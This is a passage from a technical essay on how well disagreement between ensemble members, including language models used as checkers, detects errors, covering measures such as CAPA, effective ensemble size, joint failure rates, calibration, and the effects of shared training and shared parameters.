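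Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that combines both kinds of overlap, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). They used it to argue that more capable language models make more similar mistakes. CAPA has the same form as error consistency, but the two ingredients change. On a multiple-choice question $x$, let model $j$ give option $o$ the probability $p_j(o \mid x)$. Observed agreement over $N$ questions is

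$$c^p_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \sum_o p_1(o \mid x)\,p_2(o \mid x),$$

the chance that the models match if each draws its answer at random from its own probabilities. For the agreement expected by chance, let $\bar p_j$ be the average probability that model $j$ gives the correct option and $n_x$ the number of options. Then

$$c^p_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1\bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_x\frac{1}{n_x-1},$$

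and

$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{c^p_{\text{obs}} - c^p_{\text{exp}}}{1-c^p_{\text{exp}}}.$$

The second term of $c^p_{\text{exp}}$ assumes that an independent model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. If a question has one especially tempting wrong option, two unrelated models that both choose it will look similar.

CAPA also works with plain labels, by giving the chosen option a probability of 1. With two classes it then reduces to error consistency. Suppose the 1,000 inputs from the example had four options each. The results depend on what happens in the 45 joint errors:

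| Wrong answers in the 45 joint errors | Agreement when both wrong | Detection rate | Error consistency | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 100% | 55% | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Same on 30, different on 15 | 67% | 70% | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Always different | 0% | 100% | 0.39 | 0.17 |

CAPA falls as disagreement exposes more of the errors, while error consistency stays the same. But CAPA is still 0.17 when disagreement exposes every error, because both models are right on 845 inputs instead of the 810 expected by chance. A positive CAPA therefore doesn't show that any error goes undetected.

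Using probabilities to measure agreement helps in some cases and complicates others. Goel and colleagues give the example of two models that output 0.49 and 0.51 for the same option. Their labels differ although their probabilities are nearly the same. But two identical models that each give their two options 0.51 and 0.49 have an observed agreement of only 0.50, because random draws from those probabilities would differ about half the time. The plain-label version is closer to what a monitor does if it compares only the top labels.

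### Ensembles with more than two members

The effective number of members is the number of independent models whose average would be as precise as that of the correlated ones. If $k$ members have equal error variance and an average pairwise correlation of $\phi$, it is

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}.$$

For A and B, the effective number is 2/1.39 = 1.44. As the number of members $k$ grows, the effective number approaches $1/\phi$, so any number of members with the same correlation as A and B would be equivalent to at most 2.6 independent ones. The nine language models in Kohli's panel had almost the same average correlation, 0.391, and an effective number of 2.18.

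Averaging the correlations can hide groups of near-copies, so Kohli also calculates $k/\lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations. This eigenvalue is the variance along the direction in which the members' errors vary together most. It is 1 if all the members are independent and $k$ if they are identical. In Kohli's panel the eigenvalue version gave 2.16, which suggests that no tight group dominated. The two versions can differ, however, as they do for an ensemble of three identical models and one independent of them. The average correlation is 0.5, so the first formula gives 4/2.5 = 1.6. The largest eigenvalue is 3, so the second gives 4/3 = 1.33.

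Neither number measures error detection. If each of those four models is wrong on 10% of inputs, the independent one still catches 90% of the errors of the other three, as it would in an ensemble of two, so the extra copies neither improve nor reduce detection. The low effective number shows that the copies dominate the average.

#### Joint failure

For an ensemble of any size, the errors that matter most are those that every member makes. Pairwise correlations between the models' errors don't determine how common these are. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows this with three models that are each wrong on half of all inputs. In one case, exactly two models are wrong on 75% of inputs and none is wrong on the rest. In the other, exactly one is wrong on 75% of inputs and all three are wrong on the rest. Every pair is wrong together on 25% of inputs in both cases, so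 every pairwise correlation is zero. But in a two-class task, disagreement catches all of a model's errors in the first case and only half in the second.

The gap can be much wider in a larger ensemble. Suppose ten models each err on 10% of inputs and every pair has the same table as A and B. The models might share a blind spot, so that all ten fail on 4.1% of inputs and otherwise err independently. Or difficulty might vary smoothly from input to input (following a beta distribution), in which case all ten fail on only 0.55%. The correlation is 0.39 and the effective number 2.2 in both cases. But if a warning goes out whenever any of the other nine differs from a model, the detection rate is 59% with the blind spot and 94% with smoothly varying difficulty.

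The only way to find the rate of joint failure is therefore to count the questions on which all the models fail. Chen did this for 67 language models from 21 providers to study how joint failure limits accuracy. A vote, or a program that chooses which model should answer, can only return an answer that some model gave. If all the models fail on a share $\beta$ of questions, no such method can be more accurate than $1-\beta$.

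The June 2026 version of Chen's analysis reported that all 67 language models failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500, or 5.2%. Chen compared this rate with the prediction of a statistical model in which a hidden normal variable determines whether each language model errs. Fitted to the pairwise correlations, the statistical model predicted joint failure on only 2.1% of problems. Chen attributed the difference to a common cause of failure that pairwise statistics miss. An earlier version of the analysis had mistakenly fitted the statistical model using $\phi$, the correlation between the errors themselves (0.53), instead of the correlation between the hidden variables (0.78). This made the observed rate look 32 times the predicted rate instead of 2.5 times.

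*When every model is wrong at once, no ensemble can win*, a correction from September 2026, traced all 17 joint failures to evaluation errors, of which 16 were grading defects and one was a truncated answer. Some reference answers were in a form that no response could match, such as "864 inches²". Under the new evaluation, the best model's accuracy rose from 83.6% to 98.8%. The 17 problems alone can't explain a rise that large, so the new evaluation must have changed the results on other problems too.

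Other apparent joint failures also disappeared. In June, all the models tested had failed the same 10 of 79 graduate-level science questions from which Chen had removed the answer options. Most of those questions made no sense without their options, and among 54 questions that did, there were none that every model failed. If an answer counted as correct only when all five automated judges accepted it, every model failed four of the 54. Across the benchmarks in the correction, the only remaining joint failure was on one of 124 questions from MMLU-Pro, and reviewers judged that question ambiguous.

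The mathematical argument is unaffected, but the study no longer provides evidence that today's language models have a large common blind spot. It isn't evidence that their errors are independent either. One correct answer among 67 is enough to prevent a joint failure, so an ensemble of three or five could fail together much more often. Zero joint failures in 330 problems is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.1%, at 95% confidence.

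### How well disagreement finds errors

Correlation measures show how the models' errors are related. Other measures show how well disagreement warns of error. A common one is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has more disagreement than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counted as half. A useless warning scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. When B checks A, B disagrees with 55% of A's wrong answers and 6.1% of its right ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.74. If their errors were independent, it would be 0.90.

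AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are, so a hospital can't use it to predict how many errors will go undetected. To estimate that, one can accept only the answers with the least disagreement and report the coverage, which is the share of answers accepted, and the risk, which is their error rate. Accepting A's answers only where B agrees gives a coverage of 89% and a risk of 5.1%. A perfect ranking would give a risk of zero at that coverage.

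Rejecting more answers wouldn't lower the risk below 5.1% in this case. Two labels either match or they don't, so disagreement can't rank the 890 remaining answers. With larger ensembles, the risk likewise stops falling once only unanimous answers are left, and it stays at the error rate of those answers. Unanimous answers from Kohli's nine models were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if the models had voted independently.

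A more accurate ensemble has a lower risk at any coverage even if its disagreement is uninformative, so risk should be compared with a baseline. The simplest baseline is the risk after rejecting the same number of answers at random, which is 10% for A.

#### Numerical outputs

With numerical outputs, disagreement can rank inputs correctly while being far too small. In this made-up example, two ensembles make the same errors on five inputs but have different spreads:

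| Input | Error of the average output | Spread, ensemble 1 | Spread, ensemble 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 3.3 |

Ensemble 1's spread ranks its errors perfectly, so it would be a good guide to which outputs need checking. But every error is ten times the spread, so an interval of two spreads either side of the average never contains the right answer. Ensemble 2's spread has about the right scale overall, and its intervals contain all five answers, but the spread doesn't indicate which output is worst. Multiplying the spreads by ten would correct ensemble 1, but rescaling can't help ensemble 2 because it doesn't change how the outputs are ranked.

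Two measures can detect a wrong scale. The error-to-spread ratio divides the root-mean-square error of the average output by the root-mean-square spread. It is 10 for ensemble 1 and about 1 for ensemble 2. Interval coverage is the share of right answers that fall inside a stated interval. If errors follow a normal distribution with the spread as its standard deviation, 95% of right answers should fall within 1.96 spreads of the average output.

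A ratio of 1 doesn't show that the members' errors are independent. In the previous section's model of shared and member-specific error, five members with no shared error have a ratio of 0.5, because averaging cancels much of the error but doesn't reduce the spread. The ratio reaches 1 only when the variance of the shared error is 60% of the variance of the member-specific errors. The earlier example, with standard deviations of 3 for the shared error and 1 for the member-specific errors, has a ratio of 3.4. If the spread were the same on every input and the errors were normal, its nominal 95% intervals would contain the right answer only about 44% of the time.

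### A fair test of coupled training

It is hard to isolate how fine-tuning every ensemble member from one pretrained model affects disagreement as a sign of error. A developer could compare how often disagreement detects errors in such an ensemble and in one whose members were trained independently, but the result could easily reflect some difference other than the shared pretrained model.

The members should have the same accuracy and capacity in both ensembles. Accuracy alone changes the detection rate, the risk and most of the correlations. Capacity can reasonably be matched in two ways, because an ensemble with shared layers has fewer parameters in total than separate networks of the same size. Matching the size of each member shows the effect of sharing, while matching the total number of parameters shows which ensemble makes better use of them. Stopping the better members' training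 early is a poor way to equalize accuracy, since it may change which errors they make. Comparing the ensembles at several stages of training would at least show whether the conclusion depends on when training stops.

The difficulty of the inputs is harder to control for. In the notation of the previous section, where $\theta(x)$ is the chance that a model from a given procedure errs on input $x$, two independently trained members have

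$$\phi = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}{p(1-p)}.$$

In the example where 10% of inputs were hard, the correlation is 0.64 even without coupling. A high correlation in a coupled ensemble is therefore evidence of harm from coupling only if an independent ensemble has a lower correlation on the same inputs.

Kohli controls for difficulty by sorting questions into three groups based on how much 100 human annotators disagreed about them, then simulating models that err independently within each group. Correlation above the simulated level should come from something other than difficulty. But some of it may still reflect difficulty, because questions within a group vary in difficulty and language models may not find the same questions hard as people do.

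A better control, if the developer has the resources, is to fine-tune several members from each of several pretrained models. The developer can then compare pairs from the same pretrained model with pairs from different ones on identical inputs. If the two kinds of pairs are equally accurate, any extra joint errors in the same-model pairs are due to what those pairs share. This also avoids the problem from the previous section, where a gap in the only pretrained model looks like a hard input.

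The developer should also compare disagreement with the alternative that takes the least compute, which is one model's own confidence. With 110 reviews, checking the disputed inputs finds 55 of A's errors. If checking A's 110 least confident answers finds 60, model B may not be worth running. Disagreement could still be useful if it finds errors that A makes confidently, so the developer should also test the two signals together with the same number of reviews.

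The number of errors, not the number of inputs, limits the precision of all these comparisons. If a test on 1,000 inputs produces 100 errors and disagreement detects 55 of them, a 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 45% to 65%. Such a test could miss a moderate effect of coupling.

#### Errors in the reference answers

The test also needs reference answers that don't contain the members' own errors. Chen's first results show how much damage bad references can do. If a reference is wrong and all the models are right, the evaluation records a unanimous failure. In one programming task described in OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, many valid solutions fail only because the tests import a function by a name that the task description never mentions.

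A few wrong reference labels can make the errors of good models look heavily correlated. Suppose two models err independently on 1% of two-class inputs, so disagreement reveals 99% of each model's errors, and a random 2% of the reference labels are wrong. The evaluation then marks both models wrong on the same 2% or so of inputs. Their errors appear to have a correlation of 0.66, and disagreement appears to reveal only 33% of them. If the models erred on 10% of inputs instead, the same rate of wrong labels would produce an apparent correlation of only 0.12, and disagreement would appear to reveal 78% of errors. As models improve, their errors will therefore appear more correlated on a benchmark with a fixed number of wrong labels.

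The same thing happens with numerical scores. If the true quality is $q$ and the reference is $q + \eta$, then a member $j$ with true error $e_j$ has measured error $e_j - \eta$, and the $-\eta$ is the same for every member. Afrin and Shihab prove that when $\eta$ is independent of the members' errors, its variance adds to the apparent shared error and leaves disagreement unchanged.

They propose a correction that uses two references with errors $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$. Measure one member against the first reference and another member against the second, then take the covariance of the two measured errors:

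$$\mathrm{Cov}(e_j - \eta_1,\; e_k - \eta_2) = \mathrm{Cov}(e_j, e_k).$$

The correction removes the noise if the two references' errors are unrelated to each other and to the members' errors. In a simulation that met both conditions, it recovered the true variance almost exactly.

Real references can violate these conditions in ways that make the estimated shared error too high or too low. If the two references make similar mistakes, the estimate still includes some false shared error. A reference that makes the same mistake as the members is more dangerous, because it hides their shared error. Let the members' errors be $c + u_j$, as before, and suppose the first reference also contains the error $c$. The measured error of member $j$ is then $u_j$, which is unrelated to the other measurement, so the estimated shared error is zero even if the second reference does not contain $c$. Afrin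 and Shihab therefore recommend references that work in different ways, such as an exact check of the answer and a held-out judge.

Suitable pairs of judges may be hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges from different model families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on grade-school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Two measurements of the same quality with unrelated errors shouldn't correlate negatively, except by chance, so the judges almost certainly didn't meet these conditions on the open-ended prompts. On the mathematics task, 80 pairs of answers were too few for a useful bound on the error, and they estimate that they would need about 100,000.

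For tasks with a definite answer, it may be more practical to have people check the reference answers. Reading the questions that every model failed is a quick way to start, and it was enough to overturn Chen's 17 failures. But it only finds reference answers that made right answers look wrong. If the reference answer repeats the models' mistake, their shared error is scored as a unanimous success, so people also need to check a random sample of the answers marked right.

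## What disagreement detects when members are trained independently

How much coupled training weakens disagreement as a sign of error depends on how well disagreement detects errors without it. The usual baseline is a deep ensemble, whose members differ only in their initial weights and the order of their training examples. They share the same examples, labels, architecture, loss and optimizer, and tend to learn the same kinds of pattern.

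### What a new seed changes

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, investigated why different random starts are enough to produce a useful ensemble. They trained convolutional networks of three sizes on CIFAR-10, which reached 64%, 71% and 90% accuracy, and compared the networks' weights and the labels they gave to test images. Snapshots from a single training run had similar weights and gave similar labels. Networks from different random starts had almost perpendicular weight vectors and disagreed on many more images. The labels are better evidence that the networks differ, because reordering a network's hidden units changes its weight vector without changing any output.

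Fort and colleagues also tried ways to get variety from one trained network that needed less computation, such as randomly switching off units or changing weights. The resulting networks gave much the same labels as the original. At a similar accuracy, networks trained from new random starts differed more from the original, and their advantage grew with harder tasks and more powerful networks. *Deep Ensembles* is still the standard explanation of why the method works. The 2026 review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* describes each seed as leading to a separate low-loss region of the space of possible weights.

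These networks are diverse only compared with near-copies of one network. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) says that ensemble members often converge to similar functions in practice. Both descriptions can be right, since two networks can disagree on many images and still make most of their errors on the same images. Changing the seed doesn't change $\theta(x)$, the training procedure's chance of error on input $x$, so a checker trained with a new seed will probably fail on the images that most training runs get wrong.

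### Estimating the error rate without labels

If two networks each err on a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, they could disagree on anything from none of the inputs (if they make identical errors) to $2\varepsilon$ of them (if they have no errors in common). Nakkiran and Bansal reported in 2020 that the disagreement rate is often close to $\varepsilon$ for networks trained on separate datasets. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that this nearly holds for networks trained on the same data. A developer could therefore estimate a model's error rate by training it twice and measuring how often the two copies disagree on unlabelled inputs.

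They trained networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, changing one source of randomness at a time or two together. The averages over 100 networks were:

| What differed between the networks | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Initial weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

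The last two rows show that the source of randomness hardly matters when the training images are the same. The second and third rows give a rough measure of the effect of shared data. Using the same images lowered disagreement by about an eighth, from 35.4% to 30.7%, while the error rate barely changed.

Disagreement also tracked small differences in accuracy between networks with different widths, depths and batch sizes. On three image datasets, it generally explained more than 85% of the variation in test error. When networks shared training images, the test error was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement rate.

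#### The calibration condition

Jiang and colleagues prove that the two rates are equal on average if the ensemble is calibrated. Let $\tilde h_k(x)$ be the share of all the networks the training procedure might produce that give input $x$ the label $k$. The ensemble is class-wise calibrated if, for every class $k$ and every share $q$,

$$P(Y = k \mid \tilde h_k(X) = q) = q.$$

For example, 70% of the images that 70% of networks label "cat" must really be cats.

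The proof is short for two classes. Take all the inputs that a share $q$ of networks put in class 0. Two independently trained networks disagree on such an input with probability $2q(1-q)$, since either one could be the one that chooses class 0. Calibration means that a share $q$ of these inputs really belong to class 0, and on those a network errs with probability $1-q$. The other $1-q$ belong to class 1, where it errs with probability $q$. The error rate is therefore

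$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q),$$

the same as the disagreement rate. This is true for every $q$, so it is also true of all inputs together.

The same result holds under a weaker condition that averages over the classes. Jiang and colleagues also prove that the gap between error and disagreement can't exceed a measure of how far the ensemble is from meeting this condition. For the networks in the table, the measure was 0.04 to 0.05 when they were trained on different images and about 0.10 when they were trained on the same ones. The actual gaps were about a third as large.

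Calibration is a strong assumption for error detection. At $q = 1$, it requires that any answer all possible networks agree on is right. The proof therefore excludes errors that all the networks share, which no number of extra seeds could reveal. Without calibration, the disagreement and error rates can still match, but only if inputs with too much disagreement happen to offset those with too little.

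#### Why a good estimate can still miss half the errors

The rate at which two networks disagree can match their error rate even when disagreement misses many of their errors. Suppose two networks in a two-class task each err on 100 of 1,000 inputs and disagree on 100. Exactly one of them is wrong whenever they disagree, and they make equally many errors, so each is wrong on 50 of the disputed inputs and both are wrong on another 50. The disagreement rate equals each network's error rate, but disagreement detects only 50% of each network's errors, and half of the warnings are false alarms for that network.

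When there are as many disagreements as errors, there are also as many false alarms as missed errors. With more than two classes, both numbers can be small, because two wrong networks may give different labels. But the published averages don't show how small. In the table row where only the initial weights differed, they fit any detection rate from about 46% to 91%.

Disagreement and error rates also fail to match on individual inputs. In a two-class task, if each network has probability $\theta$ of being wrong on an input, two independently trained networks disagree on it with probability $2\theta(1-\theta)$. If $\theta = 0.1$, they disagree 18% of the time, which overstates the 10% risk of error. If $\theta = 0.9$, they also disagree 18% of the time, although each is wrong 90% of the time. Jiang and colleagues note that real datasets contain many inputs of both kinds, so the overall rates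 match because the overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

#### Kirsch and Gal's reply

In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) objected that the argument is circular. A developer needs labels to know whether the ensemble is calibrated on a new dataset, and with those labels could measure the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues accepted the point and added it as a caveat to the published version of their paper.

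Kirsch and Gal also showed that the theorem doesn't depend on training several networks. If an ensemble gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and "dog" 0.3, two labels drawn at random from those probabilities differ with probability $1 - 0.7^2 - 0.3^2 = 0.42$. The figure would be the same for a single network with those probabilities. The theorem is therefore about whether predicted probabilities are right on average, and independent training matters only to the extent that it improves them.

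Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same classes. On both test sets, calibration got worse as they included inputs with more disagreement, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. Jiang and colleagues' bound is therefore loosest on the inputs where people most need it. But the gap between error and disagreement levelled off, and the error rate rose almost linearly with disagreement, so the empirical pattern held up better than the explanation for it.

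#### Changed data

A label-free estimate of error would be most valuable on a new kind of data. Jiang and colleagues tested whether disagreement could provide one using PACS, a collection of photographs, artworks, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. They trained networks on one style and tested them on the others. For networks that started from ImageNet weights, disagreement roughly matched the error rate except from photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches and sketches to photographs. The match was often worse for networks with random initial weights. This surprised Jiang and colleagues, who had expected networks that started from the same pretrained model to disagree too rarely.

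Kirsch and Gal describe a competing method that Garg and colleagues proposed in 2022. It uses labelled data of the original kind to set a confidence threshold so that the share of answers below it equals the error rate. The share of answers below the same threshold on new data is then the estimated error rate. This method was more accurate than disagreement, but it also became less accurate as the new data became less like the old. With either method, one still has to label some of the new data before relying on the estimate.

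### Different training methods

A developer who wants a checker with different errors can change more than the seed. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared 82 image classifiers to find out which changes matter most. They paired a standard network, ResNet-50, with models that differed from it in one of five ways, in increasing order of difference:

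- new initial weights
- different training settings, such as the learning rate (51 models)
- a different architecture (17 models)
- a different training objective (2 models)
- a different and usually much larger training dataset (12 models)

The main comparison used only models that labelled 74–78% of ImageNet test images correctly, so that differences in accuracy couldn't explain the results. Error inconsistency, the share of images that exactly one of the two models gets right, increased at each step.

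If two models each err on a share $p$ of images and their error inconsistency is $i$, the second model is right on $i/(2p)$ of the first one's errors, and its disagreement can reveal them. If each model errs on 24% of images, an inconsistency of 12% would mean that the second is right on a quarter of the first one's errors, and an inconsistency of 24% would mean half.

ResNet-50, which has an accuracy of 76.5%, did best when paired with a version of ALIGN with an accuracy of 75.5%, and together they reached 83.4%. ALIGN was trained on a large collection of images with a contrastive objective, which teaches a model to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. CLIP, another contrastive model, did better on human-made objects, while ResNet-50 did better on nature. When only one of the two was right, it was often the more confident one, so combining their predictions tended to pick the right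 label. Two copies of ResNet-50 with different seeds showed no such pattern. A user could infer from their disagreement that one of them might be wrong, but their confidence would give little indication of which.

Changing the method can expose more errors than changing the seed because it changes $\theta(x)$ itself, as in Littlewood and Miller's model. Suppose ImageNet contains few pictures of an unusual kind of kettle. Every ResNet-50 trained on it might then mistake such a kettle for a teapot, but a model trained on thousands of pictures of these kettles might not.

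The experiment doesn't separate the effect of changing the training data from the effect of changing the objective. Models trained on different data often had a different objective as well, and only two models had a different objective but the same data. A developer who can make only one of these changes can't tell from these results which to choose.

Adding less accurate models can also improve an ensemble. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues started with a model that was 82.9% accurate, added only models that were at most 77.4% accurate, and reached 86.7%. But using a weak model to check a stronger one causes false alarms, which this gain in accuracy doesn't reflect. A checker that is 77.4% accurate must wrongly disagree with the 82.9% model on at least 5.5% of all images.

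### More training data and larger networks

If members disagreed only because they had too little data, enough data should make them agree. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, using networks with practically unlimited training data. A prior-data fitted network takes a whole table of labelled examples and predicts the label of a new row without further training. It learns to do this from synthetic tables generated by a computer program. Each member could therefore have its own training tables, so the members had no training examples in common, but they still shared the program, the architecture and the training settings.

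The program also defines a best possible prediction for each synthetic table, namely the one that Bayes' rule gives. Let $\mathcal{A}(q_k)$ be the average distance of network $k$'s predicted probabilities from the best ones, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $\bar q$ is the average of $K$ networks' predictions,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \mathcal{A}(q_k) = \mathcal{A}(\bar q) + G,$$

where $G$ is the average improvement from combining the networks. $G$ is zero only if all the networks agree, so disagreement is a sign that it is positive. Disagreement carries no direct information about $\mathcal{A}(\bar q)$, which Hülskamp and colleagues call the shared error. With only a few networks, this term also includes some member-specific error that averaging hasn't yet cancelled.

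More training data reduced disagreement but did not eliminate it. As the number of training tables grew, the part of the error due to limited data fell 30- to 50-fold. Disagreement on real datasets fell quickly at first but flattened after about 10,000 tables, falling only from 9.1% to 7.6% for one architecture and from 6.7% to 3.7% for another. Increasing the network from 1.5 million to 9 million parameters reduced disagreement from 7.5% to 5.9%.

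Hülskamp and colleagues think that separate training runs produce different solutions, and that more data doesn't remove the differences. The gains from averaging came from a small share of inputs, plausibly ones that are rare in the synthetic tables and so have little influence on training. Larger networks probably reduced mainly the error that ensemble members share. If so, someone who measured only disagreement would underestimate the improvement.

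Real tables add further errors that all the members share. A table with very few rows may not contain enough information for any model to predict the next label. If the program never generates a relationship that exists in the real data, no member has trained on it. Disagreement can give some warning of the second problem, because training doesn't determine how the networks behave on such tables. Hülskamp and colleagues found more disagreement on datasets outside the program's range, but they haven't yet tested how well disagreement identifies individual wrong predictions.

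### Whether the spread measures uncertainty

Researchers often treat the spread of an ensemble's predictions as a measure of uncertainty caused by limited data. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, question this interpretation for models large enough to fit all their training examples exactly. They studied random-feature models, which are simplified neural networks that compute many random functions of the input and learn only how to weight them. The members of each ensemble learn from the same data but use different random functions.

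Dern and colleagues prove that the average of infinitely many such models equals a single model with infinitely many random functions. Call this infinitely wide model $h_\infty$. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the mean here is $h_\infty$, so for a member $h$,

$$\mathrm{Var}[h(x)] = \mathbb{E}\left[(h(x) - h_\infty(x))^2\right].$$

The spread at an input therefore shows how much a member's prediction would typically change if the member became infinitely wide. Suppose the right answer is 10 and $h_\infty$ predicts 12. Small members might predict 9, 12 and 15, and much wider ones might predict 11.9, 12 and 12.1. Widening the members nearly eliminates the spread without any new data, but the average prediction is still too high by 2.

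Real neural networks learn their features, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Dern and colleagues cite 2022 experiments by Abe and colleagues as evidence that something similar happens in these networks. The combined predictions of four networks correlated strongly, input by input, with those of one network four times as wide, on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

The result depends on what one assumes about the random functions. If their values follow a normal distribution, the ensemble's variance is proportional to that of a Gaussian process, a statistical model that many researchers treat as the gold standard for uncertainty. Dern and colleagues object that this assumption is unrealistic for common neural networks. With some standard features, for instance, a feature's values on the training examples determine its value on any new input, which can't happen if the values are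 normally distributed in the way the assumption requires.

Other researchers have defended a Bayesian reading of deep ensembles. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Wilson and Izmailov argued in 2020 that averaging the members approximates averaging over the plausible settings of a network's weights. That year, Pearce and colleagues showed that an ensemble approximates Bayesian inference if training pulls each member towards its own random draw from a prior distribution. Standard deep ensembles omit that step, and the review concludes that they lack the formal justification of traditional Bayesian methods.

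Spread can be useful even if it has no Bayesian interpretation. Inputs whose predictions would change in a larger model may also be the ones the current model gets wrong, and labelled data can show whether they are. The size of the spread needs a separate check. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) reports that independently seeded models of a robot's motion were overconfident by a factor of 5.2 when predicting 100 steps ahead, and that intervals that should have contained 68% of outcomes contained only 15%. In the earlier model of shared and member-specific error, an error 5.2 times the spread would require the shared error to have at least 13 times the variance of the member-specific errors. Using different seeds therefore didn't make these models' errors independent.

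### Disagreement between right answers

Independent randomness can make ensemble members disagree even when every answer is right. If a robot arm can pass an obstacle on either side, and the people who demonstrated the task used both routes, two well-trained models may choose different ones. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* classes this as variation in the task itself rather than a gap in the model's knowledge.

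Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Making two action heads agree*, measured how much this matters in a simulated task built with two valid routes. Their models use flow matching, which gradually turns random noise into a sequence of movements. In ensembles of independently trained models, 92–95% of the average distance between members' outputs came from pairs that had taken different valid routes. The share would be 94%, for example, if the routes were equally likely and 150 mm apart, and two movements along the same route differed by 10 mm. The average distance would then be 80 mm, with pairs on different routes contributing 75 mm.

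The cause of this problem was the fresh noise that each sample started from, not independent training, since comparing two samples from one model gave almost the same share, 93–95%. Better training wouldn't solve it, because two models that had learned the demonstrators' behaviour perfectly would still choose different routes half the time.

Giving all the members the same initial noise cut the share of pairs that took different routes from about half to between 6% and 19%. Depending on the ensemble, the average distance between outputs fell to 17–57% of its earlier value, while the part due to differences within a route fell only to 62–93%. Sharing the noise had this effect because the members had the same architecture and training data, so they tended to turn the same noise into the same route. It made almost no difference when Sun and colleagues compared two parts of one model that represented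 movements differently, one as joint angles and the other as positions.

Velocity-field disagreement (VFD) gives members the same noise, compares their next steps from the same intermediate state, and gives more weight to later stages of the process. In Sun and colleagues' ensembles, using the same noise and intermediate state cut the share of disagreement due to different routes from 92–95% to 44–72%, and the full method cut it to 1–34%. These figures come from a task designed to have two routes, and they don't show that VFD detects more failures.

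The effect may be much smaller in ordinary tasks. Sun and colleagues compared the joint-angle and position outputs of a single model on LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated household tasks they didn't design. The comparison raised false alarms on 9.8% of successful steps where the demonstrations suggested more than one valid action, and on 8.2% of the other successful steps. But the model rarely used the less common option even when the demonstrations included it, so its outputs had few chances to follow different valid routes.

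## Members that share parameters

Five separate networks take about five times as much memory and computation as one. Many ensembles therefore share most of their weights between members. Sharing leaves the members fewer ways to differ, so they may disagree less without making fewer errors. The size of the effect depends on which weights they share.

### Several heads on one trunk

In a multi-head ensemble, the members share the lower layers of one network, called the trunk, and each has its own output layers, called a head. The trunk runs once for each input and produces a list of numbers, the input's internal representation, which every head uses to compute an answer. Training adjusts each head's weights using that head's errors, and adjusts the trunk's weights using the combined errors of all the heads.

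The version that needs the least compute gives each member only its own linear layer, or head, on top of a shared trunk. The heads start from different random weights but learn from the same representations, labels and loss. Once the trunk stops changing, and with the usual penalty on large weights, that learning problem has exactly one best solution, so fully trained heads all end up with the same weights. In *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction*, Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020) found that the heads' predictions on CIFAR-10 were almost identical on all test images.

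*Why M Heads are Better than One* (Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2015) proposed TreeNets, which branch earlier so that each member has several layers of its own. In one comparison by Havasi and colleagues, TreeNet members shared the first two of a network's three groups of layers. These members disagreed more than single-layer heads did, but their predictions were still significantly correlated.

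#### What the trunk leaves out

Let $f(x)$ be the trunk's representation of input $x$, and let $g_j$ be the function that head $j$ computes, so that member $j$ outputs $g_j(f(x))$. If two inputs have the same representation, $f(x) = f(x')$, then

$$g_j(f(x)) = g_j(f(x')) \quad \text{for every } j.$$

Suppose $x$ is a normal CT scan and $x'$ shows a small bleed that the shared representation omits. Every member gives the same output for both scans, so the disagreement is the same too. If normal scans like $x$ are common, training makes the members agree on "no bleed" for them, so they also agree on "no bleed" for $x'$. If the members instead disagreed on both scans, every warning about a scan like $x'$ would come with false alarms on scans like $x$.

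Exact matches may be rare, but near matches have almost the same effect. If the two representations are a distance $\delta$ apart and no head's output changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance, the spreads on the two inputs differ by at most $L\delta$.

Separate networks can all lose the same information, but only if it is lost in every training run. Suppose 30% of training runs produce a network that can't represent the small bleed. Heads that share a trunk would then all miss it 30% of the time, while five independently trained networks would all miss it only 0.2% of the time. However, if the training data contains nothing from which a network could learn to represent such bleeds, every network will miss them and training separate networks won't help.

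Disagreement among heads on a shared trunk can still be a useful warning when an input's representation is unlike any in the training data, because training then doesn't determine the heads' outputs. The warning fails when the trunk gives an unusual input an ordinary representation.

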